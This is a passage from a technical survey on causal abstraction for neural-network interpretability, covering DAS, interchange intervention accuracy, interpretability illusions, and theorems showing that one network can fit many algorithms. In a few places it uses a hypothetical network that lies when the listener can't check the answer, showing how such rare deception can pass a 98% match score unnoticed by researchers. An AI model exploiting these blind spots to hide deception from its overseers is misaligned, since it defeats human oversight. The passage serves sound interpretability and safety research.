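Geiger's group first tried DAS on small networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. In one network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% when they gave each of the two equality variables eight dimensions of the first layer, and 88% with one dimension each. A brute-force search through groups of unrotated units reached at most 60%. In the third layer, DAS scored 50%, which is chance. An alternative high-level model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object,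 stayed near 50% in every layer.

These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they may be somewhat flattering. The comparison with the rival is more convincing than the 100% by itself, since a search that could fit anything in this network would have fitted the rival as well. (In an untrained network with very large layers, DAS can raise IIA well above chance.)

Even a perfect score needs interpreting. A second experiment on BERT, using the task with negated sentences, found a 100% match for a model with two variables, one for whether the sentence contains a "not" and one for the relation between the two nouns. Training a further rotation inside the part matched to the relation split it almost perfectly into one piece for each noun. BERT had stored the two nouns there, and swapping both nouns also swaps the relation between them. The score was therefore correct,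 but it did not show that BERT had worked out the relation by that point. The equality network passed the corresponding check, because an attempt to extract the first object's identity from its equality variable scored only about 50%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method so that it also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they instructed to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. They wrote four high-level models that solve the task. One has a variable for whether the price meets the lower limit, another has variables for whether it meets each limit, a third computes the midpoint of the range, and the fourth treats the two limits as a single unit.

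Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, and both limit-checking models reached an IIA of about 85% or more. The other two models peaked at around 72%. These scores understate the difference, because random rotations scored about 50% for the limit-checking models and 60% for the other two. The limit-checking models therefore beat their baseline by about 35 points, and the others by about 12.

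In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS as one tool among several to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of going round a circle of twelve months the way the Clock networks do with their numbers. Swapping the starting month just before one processing step in layer 18 gave an IIA above 95%. Just after that step, the IIA was about 80 points lower, which suggests that the model had by then used the month to compute the sum.

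They then tested a prediction about pairs that mixed two tasks. They had trained each rotation on a single task, so none had been trained on such pairs. If months and plain sums share a mechanism, swapping activations from "6+8=" into any question about months should make the model answer "February". These swaps worked about as often as the model answers questions about months correctly. This seems better evidence for the algorithm than a few extra points of IIA on one task would be.

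In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) shorten the search by first comparing the effects of many quick swaps to find promising locations, so that DAS has to search only those. On multiple-choice questions with the language model Gemma-2-2B, this nearly matched the accuracy of a full DAS search in about a twentieth of the time. They use separate sets of pairs for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final test. They also caution that a high IIA supports a match on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

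### Average and worst-case error

IIA is an average, whereas the theory of approximate abstraction started from the worst case. The running example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) is the climate pattern El Niño. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, and the high-level model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. For any wind pattern, we can compute the detailed temperatures and then summarise them, or summarise the wind and compute the temperature with the high-level model. The error is the distance between the two results. The high-level model is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if the error never exceeds $\alpha$, whatever the intervention and the background conditions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives exact abstraction.

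When the output is yes or no, each swap has an error of 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the worst-case error 1. For example, we can give the hand-built equality network from the previous section whole numbers from 0 to 200 as inputs. If we swap the units for the first pair, the network fails only when one pair's numbers are 200 apart and the other's are 1 apart. That happens in 1,600 of about 1.6 billion combinations, or about one in a million. IIA is 99.9999%, but the worst-case error is 1, the same as for a network that fails every time.

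Beckers and colleagues also define measures between these extremes. One averages the error over background conditions but uses the worst intervention. Another is the probability that the error is at least a given size, again under the worst intervention. They also weight each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by how likely it is. For example, setting a room to 70°F rarely involves superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that case gets little weight.

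The choice matters for networks too. Suppose a high-level model has a variable for the month, and swaps always fail for December but work for every other month. If each month comes up equally often, IIA is 11/12, or about 92%. Under the worst intervention, the average error is 100%. The second figure is more useful for finding out whether a network departs from the algorithm in any particular situation.

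A small error in the network can also become a large one in the high-level model. The equality network outputs 0 for "yes" and a positive number for "no", so a copy that outputs 0.001 where the original outputs 0 is almost identical but gives the opposite answer. This is why Beckers and colleagues convert a low-level error bound into a high-level one by multiplying it by the largest ratio of high-level distance to low-level distance. In this example, that ratio is at least 1,000.

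### What two high scores say about each other

The exact criterion requires one high-level model to fit both networks. If we accept high scores instead of exact fits, the conclusion is weaker than it may seem.

Suppose two networks each score 90% against the same $H$ on the same 100 interventions, and the output is yes or no. Each network departs from $H$ ten times. If they depart on the same ten interventions, both give the opposite answer to $H$ each time, so they agree with each other on all 100. If they never depart on the same intervention, they disagree on 20 and agree on 80. If the departures are independent, they agree on about 82, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. In general, for error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ that add up to no more than 1,

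$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; \text{disagreement between the networks} \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

If two networks depart from $H$ on exactly the same swaps, they may well share an algorithm that $H$ describes imperfectly. If they depart from it on different swaps, they may have less in common than we would infer from their scores, or the search may have found a poor alignment map for one of them. Both networks score 90% in every case, so we have to compare their outputs swap by swap to tell the cases apart.

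Small differences can also add up across a series of models, because approximate sameness is not transitive, unlike exact sameness relative to a fixed $H$. Suppose there are ten models of increasing size, and each gives a different output from the next on 2% of interventions. If each of the nine steps affects different interventions, the smallest and largest models disagree on 18%. If the changes fall at random and the output is yes or no, they disagree on about 15%, because some later changes undo earlier ones. With a tolerance of 5%, every model would count as the same as its neighbour, but models only three steps apart could fail.

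Testing every size against one fixed high-level model $H$ limits this drift, so it is safer than comparing each size with the next. If each of the ten models disagrees with $H$ on at most 5% of interventions, no two of them can disagree on more than 10%, however many sizes lie between them.

Neither precaution helps if $H$ omits a variable that rarely affects the output. Imagine a network that answers truthfully unless it computes that the listener can't check the answer, in which case it lies. Suppose the variable for whether the listener can check changes the output on 200 of 10,000 test pairs. A high-level model that omits this variable and always predicts the truthful answer can still score 98%, while the complete model scores 100%. In practice, that two-point gap could easily be mistaken for the network's ordinary errors.

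The 98% reflects the choice of test pairs as much as the network. If we select pairs so that the variable matters in half of them, the incomplete model's agreement falls to 50%. But we can only select such pairs if we already suspect the variable exists. This is a serious problem for rare behaviour. A network that lies on one question in fifty looks honest on average, so a researcher with no suspicion would have little reason to look further.

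### Swaps that create unnatural states

An interchange intervention combines part of one real run with the rest of another, and the network may never reach that combination by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can produce a convincing result for the wrong reason, an effect they called an "interpretability illusion".

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

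$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Unit $h_1$ also holds the input, but it is disconnected, meaning nothing later depends on it. Unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now swap along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$. By the formula above, this adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap uses the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit $h_1$ to change the dormant unit $h_2$, which changes the output. Both directions have an IIA of 100%, but only $h_3$ carries the signal when the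 network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later components use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 ordinary units, contributes almost nothing.

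That block passes its results on through only 768 channels, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later. DAS can exploit these disconnected directions. The researchers used DAS to look for the position signal in the block's activations and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

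| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole block, and removing the part of that direction that shouldn't matter eliminated most of the effect. They concluded that the swap had activated a dormant pathway. They did not reject DAS in general, because the direction in the residual stream passed their other tests.

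Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a genuine counterpart of a variable may well include some of these. They applied the removal test to the copying network and found that even $h_3$ fails it. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this new direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

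However, this calculation uses the shortened vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping. Rescaling restores the whole effect for $h_3$, giving an output of 5, although the reply says it would make the result even worse. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for $v$, because the network has one output and so only one direction that can affect it. The removal test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this example. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer gives $v$ the role of $h_3$.

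The reply is stronger on GPT-2. The model gets over 90% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They repeated the search and got similar figures, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that a reduction in preference can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer.

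Both points seem fair. Anyone who relied on IIA would have dismissed the direction in the MLP, so the GPT-2 experiment isn't an example of a misleadingly high IIA, though the copying network shows that one is possible. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on recalling facts, in which Makelov's group trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction like that can match a trivial high-level model that returns the source's answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for any other pair.

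Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that interventions commonly produce unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They proved that something similar happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also tested three popular methods in real language models, including DAS in Alpaca, and found that each one shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

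Many of these states are harmless. If the next layer ignores the unusual part, or responds only to whether a number is positive, the computation continues as normal. The harmful cases involve pathways that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues built a small network that answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active and "B" otherwise. One of the three is inactive on every natural input. They took the activations for a B input and added the average difference between the activations for A inputs and B inputs, which is a cruder intervention than an interchange. The answer changed to A, as a researcher would hope, but only because the normally inactive unit had become active.

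Such effects can also depend on the context. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives the expected answer when another signal is below 0.75. Above that, the answer becomes a third option, "C", which natural inputs produce only when the signal is at least 1. A test that used only low values of the signal would miss this.

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by adding a term to the rotation's training loss that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same high-level values. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone cut the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99% either way, so it hardly distinguished the two rotations. Yet rotations that produced less natural states tended to do worse on classes outside the training set. In Alpaca, giving the extra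 term a small weight also made the swapped states more natural without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues say that this only reduces the risk of a swap using hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Two networks could therefore both reach a high IIA against the same $H$ even if only one of them uses the matching pathway in ordinary runs. Reporting how far the swaps move each network from its natural states would at least show where to be suspicious.

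### Statistical guarantees

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample. If they draw the pairs independently and fix the sample size in advance, a standard bound shows how many they need. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to test

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

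pairs. For 95% confidence, that means 738 swaps to get within five percentage points and 18,445 to get within one.

In practice, researchers look at the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, which invalidates the bound. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the bound with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so researchers can check as often as they like and stop at any point. The simplest version has a wider margin, 4.6 points after 5,000 swaps instead of 1.9. A more refined version narrows quickly when the results vary little. In one test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, it certified an IIA of at least 90% after 64 runs, while the simple version needed 1,141.

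Asiaee also shows how to compare two explanations by testing both on the same swaps. In one case their scores differed by 3.3 points, which was detectable only with the refined method, because it cut the margin of error from the simple method's 6.7 points to 1.6. Reporting the best of many candidates requires a further correction, because the best score is partly luck. The same concern applies to DAS results taken from the best of several runs, unless the researcher tests that run on fresh pairs.

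All of these guarantees apply only to a stated population of inputs and interventions. Asiaee's digit network has a layer of 512 units, and one simplified version of it keeps 256 of them. The simplified version matched the original 99.0% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being included in the swap, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate for the 10% condition therefore doesn't cover the 50% condition.

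A certificate for the average also reveals little about rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one swap in 10,000 fails, a researcher needs about 30,000 swaps without a failure. Ruling out failures as rare as those of the equality network would take about 3 million swaps. Asiaee's method lets researchers concentrate on interventions they suspect will fail, then reweight the results to keep the overall estimate correct. This helps them find failures, but it can slow certification. In the digit test that took 64 runs, it roughly doubled that number.

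Asiaee states that the method addresses how accurately we have estimated a score, not whether the high-level model captures the network's real causal structure. More samples don't help with the second question. In the copying network, swaps along $h_3$ and swaps along $v$ always succeed, so both directions would receive the same certificate.

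## Proofs that one network can fit many algorithms

A match between a network and a high-level model means little if every rival model would also have matched. Philosophers ran into this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks.

### From stones to networks

According to an early account of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can map the system's states onto the program's states so that the program's states occur in the right order. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this account makes computation trivial. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a stone warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every minute. If we label the stone's first state A, its second B, its third A and so on, the stone goes through the machine's states in the right order.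 With other labels, it would go through the states of some other machine.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that labelling whole states isn't enough. The state of a computation has several components, like the cells of a memory, and each component needs its own counterpart in the physical system. The counterparts must also affect one another as the program's rules require, including in situations that never come up. The stone fails this test because no part of it corresponds to a single memory cell, so we can't change one cell, leave the others alone and get the results the program requires.

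Constructive abstraction has much the same requirement. Alignment maps relax it, because the counterparts no longer have to be parts of the network as its designers built it. If any invertible map is allowed, one network can again fit many algorithms.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves under five assumptions that, with unrestricted alignment maps, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

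1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the later layers choose it, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have its own unit, in a suitable order, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
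5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild, but some networks violate them. The hand-built equality network violates the second, because its first hidden layer is zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, satisfy the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, since the model may be unable to rank some words first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

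The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Suppose one of its layers has two units and keeps all 1,000 possible inputs distinct. We give each input a serial number by writing its digits in a row, so (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. Then we choose an alignment map that turns the layer's two activations into two new coordinates, each holding the whole serial number, so the input (1, 2, 3) is represented as (123, 123).

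We match the first coordinate to $S = x + y$, since it determines the value of $S$. For example, 123 gives $S = 1 + 2 = 3$. The second coordinate matches no variable, but it records the base input. Swapping in the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 9) changes the layer's description to (459, 123). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. In the algorithm, $S$ is now 9 and $z$ is still 3, so the output is 12. We therefore let (459, 123) stand for some unused activations from which the later layers output 12, and treat the other mismatched pairs the same way.

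The rival algorithm first computes $T = y + z$ and then adds $x$. With the same base and source, $T$ is 14 and $x$ is 1, so the answer should be 15. We let (459, 123) stand for activations that lead to 15 instead. The network hasn't changed, and both algorithms now have an IIA of 100%.

The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. There are always unused ones, because activations can be any real numbers and the inputs, even if infinite, are countable. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer for algorithms with many variables. It covers interchange interventions, including combinations of several, but not arbitrary settings of the units. This limit matters little in practice, because researchers use interchange interventions.

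The construction meets Chalmers's conditions, at least for these interventions, because each variable has its own coordinate, and changing that coordinate has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

If the class $\mathcal{C}$ contains every invertible map, saying that two networks "run the same algorithm" means only that they give the same answers. A network that checks permutations by sorting and one that keeps a tally would each fit both procedures, provided they meet the assumptions. The test could then detect only differences such as size, since a small network may lack the layers that an algorithm needs.

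### Untrained networks that pass

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one in practice. They repeated the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality, but replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it. With rotations, IIA fell sharply at the third layer, as Geiger's group had found. With the flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The rotation results had seemed to show where the network held its equality variables, but the difference between layers disappeared with more powerful maps. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

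The next experiment used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable that records which of the two names is repeated. The networks were Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

Flexible maps gave a perfect or nearly perfect IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. In the 410M model, which starts to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps needed a partly trained model to score that well. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly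 in step with the model's accuracy.

A network that fails at the task can pass this test because the map can help produce the right answers. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its usual wrong answer. A swap creates a combination that the inverse map can send to almost any activations, including ones that happen to produce the right answer. The exact definition would exclude such a network because it also covers runs with no intervention, but IIA measures only runs with swaps. With flexible maps, a network's accuracy therefore no longer limits its IIA, even roughly.

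The experiment most relevant to comparing networks is in the paper's appendix. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs match. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then returns "yes" if either check succeeds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then returns "yes" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues used swaps during training to make some networks run one algorithm and some run the other. They then tested each kind of network against both algorithms at the layer where they had built in the variables.

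| Network's algorithm | Alignment maps | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | non-linear | about 100% | nearly the same |
| And-Or | linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| And-Or | non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

We know that these networks differ because their training made them differ. Linear maps detect the difference, but if we had used only flexible maps, we would have concluded that all of these networks run the same algorithm.

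### Many explanations without any alignment map

Banning flexible maps doesn't make the algorithm unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this using only groups of ordinary units, in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

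There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. We can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or we can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and tried every way of matching their intermediate steps to groups of units in a network. Both algorithms fitted the same network with an IIA of 100%. Between them, they had 159 perfect matchings, not counting redundant ones.

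They also searched in the other direction, starting from the network's parts. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining piece that still computed XOR. They found 85 such pieces, which researchers call circuits (in a different sense from a logic circuit like $M$). They then listed every way of reading each circuit's units as logical steps and found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

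One unit can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "or" if we count activations of 1 and 2 as true, and "and" if we count only 2 as true. These readings only have to be consistent with the activations in ordinary runs, which is a weaker test than the interchange interventions that the 159 placements passed.

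As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. These counts are partly underestimates, since the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

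Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity for alternatives. If the same trends held in language models, a match in a larger model would be weaker evidence than a match in a smaller one, unless the larger model's extra abilities used up its extra capacity. Nobody has shown that they do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

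The definition of sameness is relative to a stated $H$, so it allows one network to implement several algorithms. But if two networks both implement $H$, we can't infer that $H$ is *the* algorithm that each of them runs, because each may implement an incompatible $H'$ just as well. The same algorithm can also fit a network at multiple locations. A researcher who wants to move a monitor from one network to the other needs to know which parts correspond, and there may be dozens of equally good answers.

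Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. That standard seems reasonable for studying a single network but is less helpful for comparing two, since predicting and controlling each separately doesn't show whether they work the same way. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question either, because many explanations in these experiments were about equally simple. A stricter option is to require that an explanation account for the whole network, including a causal reason for ignoring whatever it leaves out.

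### Inputs that always agree

A further puzzle needs neither flexible maps nor spare units. Consider a network with inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the rules

$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

The output is $X_5$, and nothing uses $X_4$, so the output depends on $X_1$ but not on $X_2$. But suppose we test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

In one example, the high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. We match $Y_1$ with $X_2$, which is the wrong input, $Y_2$ with $X_3$, and $Y_3$ with $X_5$. On the input (0, 0), setting $X_3$ to 1 makes the network output 1, and setting $Y_2$ to 1 makes the chain output 1. The other cases also agree. The chain therefore passes every test of an intermediate variable, even though it wrongly implies that $X_2$ controls the output. The error appears only on inputs like (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and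 the chain outputs 0.

The chain is valid for the inputs we tested, and any explanation needs a stated range of inputs. But that doesn't make $X_2$ the cause of anything, even within that range. Looking inside a network was supposed to reveal how it produces its output, so that we could say what would happen on inputs outside that range.

The puzzle gets worse with two networks. Suppose a second network is identical except that its output depends on $X_2$ and ignores $X_1$. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), both networks fit the same chain, with $Y_1$ matched to $X_2$ in both, so they count as running the same algorithm. Yet they give opposite answers to (1, 0). Similarly, if every test conversation about wrongdoing also had a listener who didn't know the facts, the two lying models could both fit a high-level model with a variable for ignorance, even if one responds to the topic and the other to the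 listener's ignorance. Only conversations with wrongdoing or an ignorant listener, but not both, would reveal the difference.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

The simplest reply to the theorem is to permit only linear maps. This restriction is principled if the linear representation hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, networks store each piece of information along particular directions, or in flat subspaces, of their activation space. One reason to believe it is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information stored this way. Studies using linear methods have also found apparent counterparts for variables in arithmetic, sentiment, grammar, factual recall and the truth of statements.

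There is also evidence that networks store some variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are weaker counterexamples than they may seem, since a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane as easily as a line. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a clearer exception in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activations along that direction. If a symbol appeared twice, both positions were stored along the same line, and no rotation could separate them. But they know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

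Restricting the maps helps when comparing two networks as well as when studying one, provided that both are tested with the same class of maps. The And-Or experiment is good evidence for this. But if one network stores a variable linearly and the other doesn't, a restriction to linear maps will make them look different even if they run the same algorithm. Sutter and colleagues saw a hint of this while training a single network. In the later layers, linear maps fitted And-Or-And increasingly well at first and then got worse, while flexible maps kept fitting it. They suggest that the network may have kept the algorithm but changed how it stored the variables, though they haven't tested this.

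Linear maps are also more powerful in wider layers, because the search for a rotation has more chances to succeed by accident. And restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't solve the problem for the XOR networks or the inputs that always agree, because ordinary groups of units are enough to cause it there.

Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis tempting because the linear scores followed Pythia's competence so closely, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. To test whether a network stores its variables linearly, we would need a method that doesn't already assume the answer. They call the choice between strict and flexible maps the non-linear representation dilemma, because we may miss what a network computes if we use strict maps, and may credit it with computations it doesn't perform if we use flexible ones.

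### Requiring the match to extend to new cases

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In the adding network, the map was a table of serial numbers, so it was undefined for any input not in the table.

Even flexible maps failed to align the trained network with one algorithm for hierarchical equality. The algorithm's only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, and its IIA was about 50% with every kind of map. With 1,000 training pairs, the map could memorise them and reached an IIA of over 99% on those pairs. With the usual 1,280,000, it couldn't exceed 55% even on the pairs it was trained on. The activations still contained the information about the first object, as no two inputs gave identical activations. But by the third layer, the closest states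 with different equality values were about 45 times further apart than the closest states with the same values, compared with about twice as far apart in the raw inputs. The network had made differences that were irrelevant to the task relatively small. The proof holds however small those differences are, but a map can be trained in practice only if they are large enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude from these experiments that the required maps are strikingly hard to find. That is right for the first-object algorithm but too optimistic in general, since the researchers found maps for the other algorithms, including in untrained networks. Those maps even worked on new sentences, as long as the names were familiar.

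The result changed when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing. In the untrained 410M Pythia model, even the flexible map failed. In the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. This is probably the most useful of the replies for comparing two networks, because it distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't without assuming anything about linearity. It also shows that held-back examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that a memorised table couldn't cover. It is less clear whether the same precaution would separate two trained networks with different algorithms, because nobody reran the And-Or experiment this way.

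Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and accept the theorem's conclusion, just as they accept that $M^*$ implements $M$. They also ask for an explanation that predicts new cases, because we normally see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and may want to know how it will behave after further training.

They support this with *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tests methods for predicting when a language model will answer correctly. One method checks whether the model's key causal variables are in place on a given input, and the other predicts correctness from the values of those variables. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Both methods worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they beat methods that used features of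 the activations without regard to their causal role. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two amounts, for example, an unfamiliar input might give the price in Turkish lira.

This is good evidence that some matches reveal more about a network than others, but on its own it helps only with one network at a time. The sorting network and the tally network both answer correctly for every list, so an explanation that predicts correct answers will do equally well for both, however different they are inside. To compare networks, we would have to predict the results of *interventions* on new inputs, as the study of Llama's month arithmetic did within one model.

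### Deciding in advance what counts as an intervention

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) locate the difficulty at an earlier step, in how we link a causal model to the actions we take to test it. They illustrate it with a conversation between two researchers. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will not affect $A$. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ changes to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ too. When he tries something else and $A$ stays the same, she concludes that she was right.

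Sofia could never have been wrong, because she accepts an action as the intended intervention only if it produces the predicted result. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular rule, every causal model that fits what we passively observe also passes every experiment. They also prove that avoiding circularity requires giving up at least one of four seemingly desirable requirements.

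The serial-number construction is similarly circular, because we decided what the combination (459, 123) stood for by looking up the answer it had to give. Training an alignment map to maximise IIA is somewhat circular too, since the search keeps whichever operation gives the predicted output. On this view, the theorem is less an objection to causal abstraction than to letting the results determine what counts as setting a variable. Sutter and colleagues make a related point when they cite the paper as a counterargument to critics of DAS. They say that whether a swap is misleading depends on the definition of causality in use.

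The remedy is to use some other rule to decide what counts as an intervention, before seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues describe five rules that aren't circular. The same approach works for comparing two networks, as long as the same rule applies to both. In their view, however, every test of a causal model is relative to some such rule, so two researchers with different rules could reach different conclusions about the same pair of networks, even if both followed their rules correctly.

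### Which re-descriptions preserve causal meaning

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an independent reason for preferring some maps to others. It starts with a network whose activations already divide into blocks, one for each concept. Methods that learn such blocks can often identify each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it, a property known as block identifiability. Two training runs may therefore describe the same block in different coordinates. The paper examines which changes of coordinates preserve the block's causal meaning.

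By their theorem, a re-description preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of an invertible change within each block followed by a reordering of the coordinates. We also have to keep track of where each block has gone. The changes within a block can be arbitrarily non-linear, as long as they don't mix one block with another.

A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let two blocks hold one binary variable each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and re-describe them as

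$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

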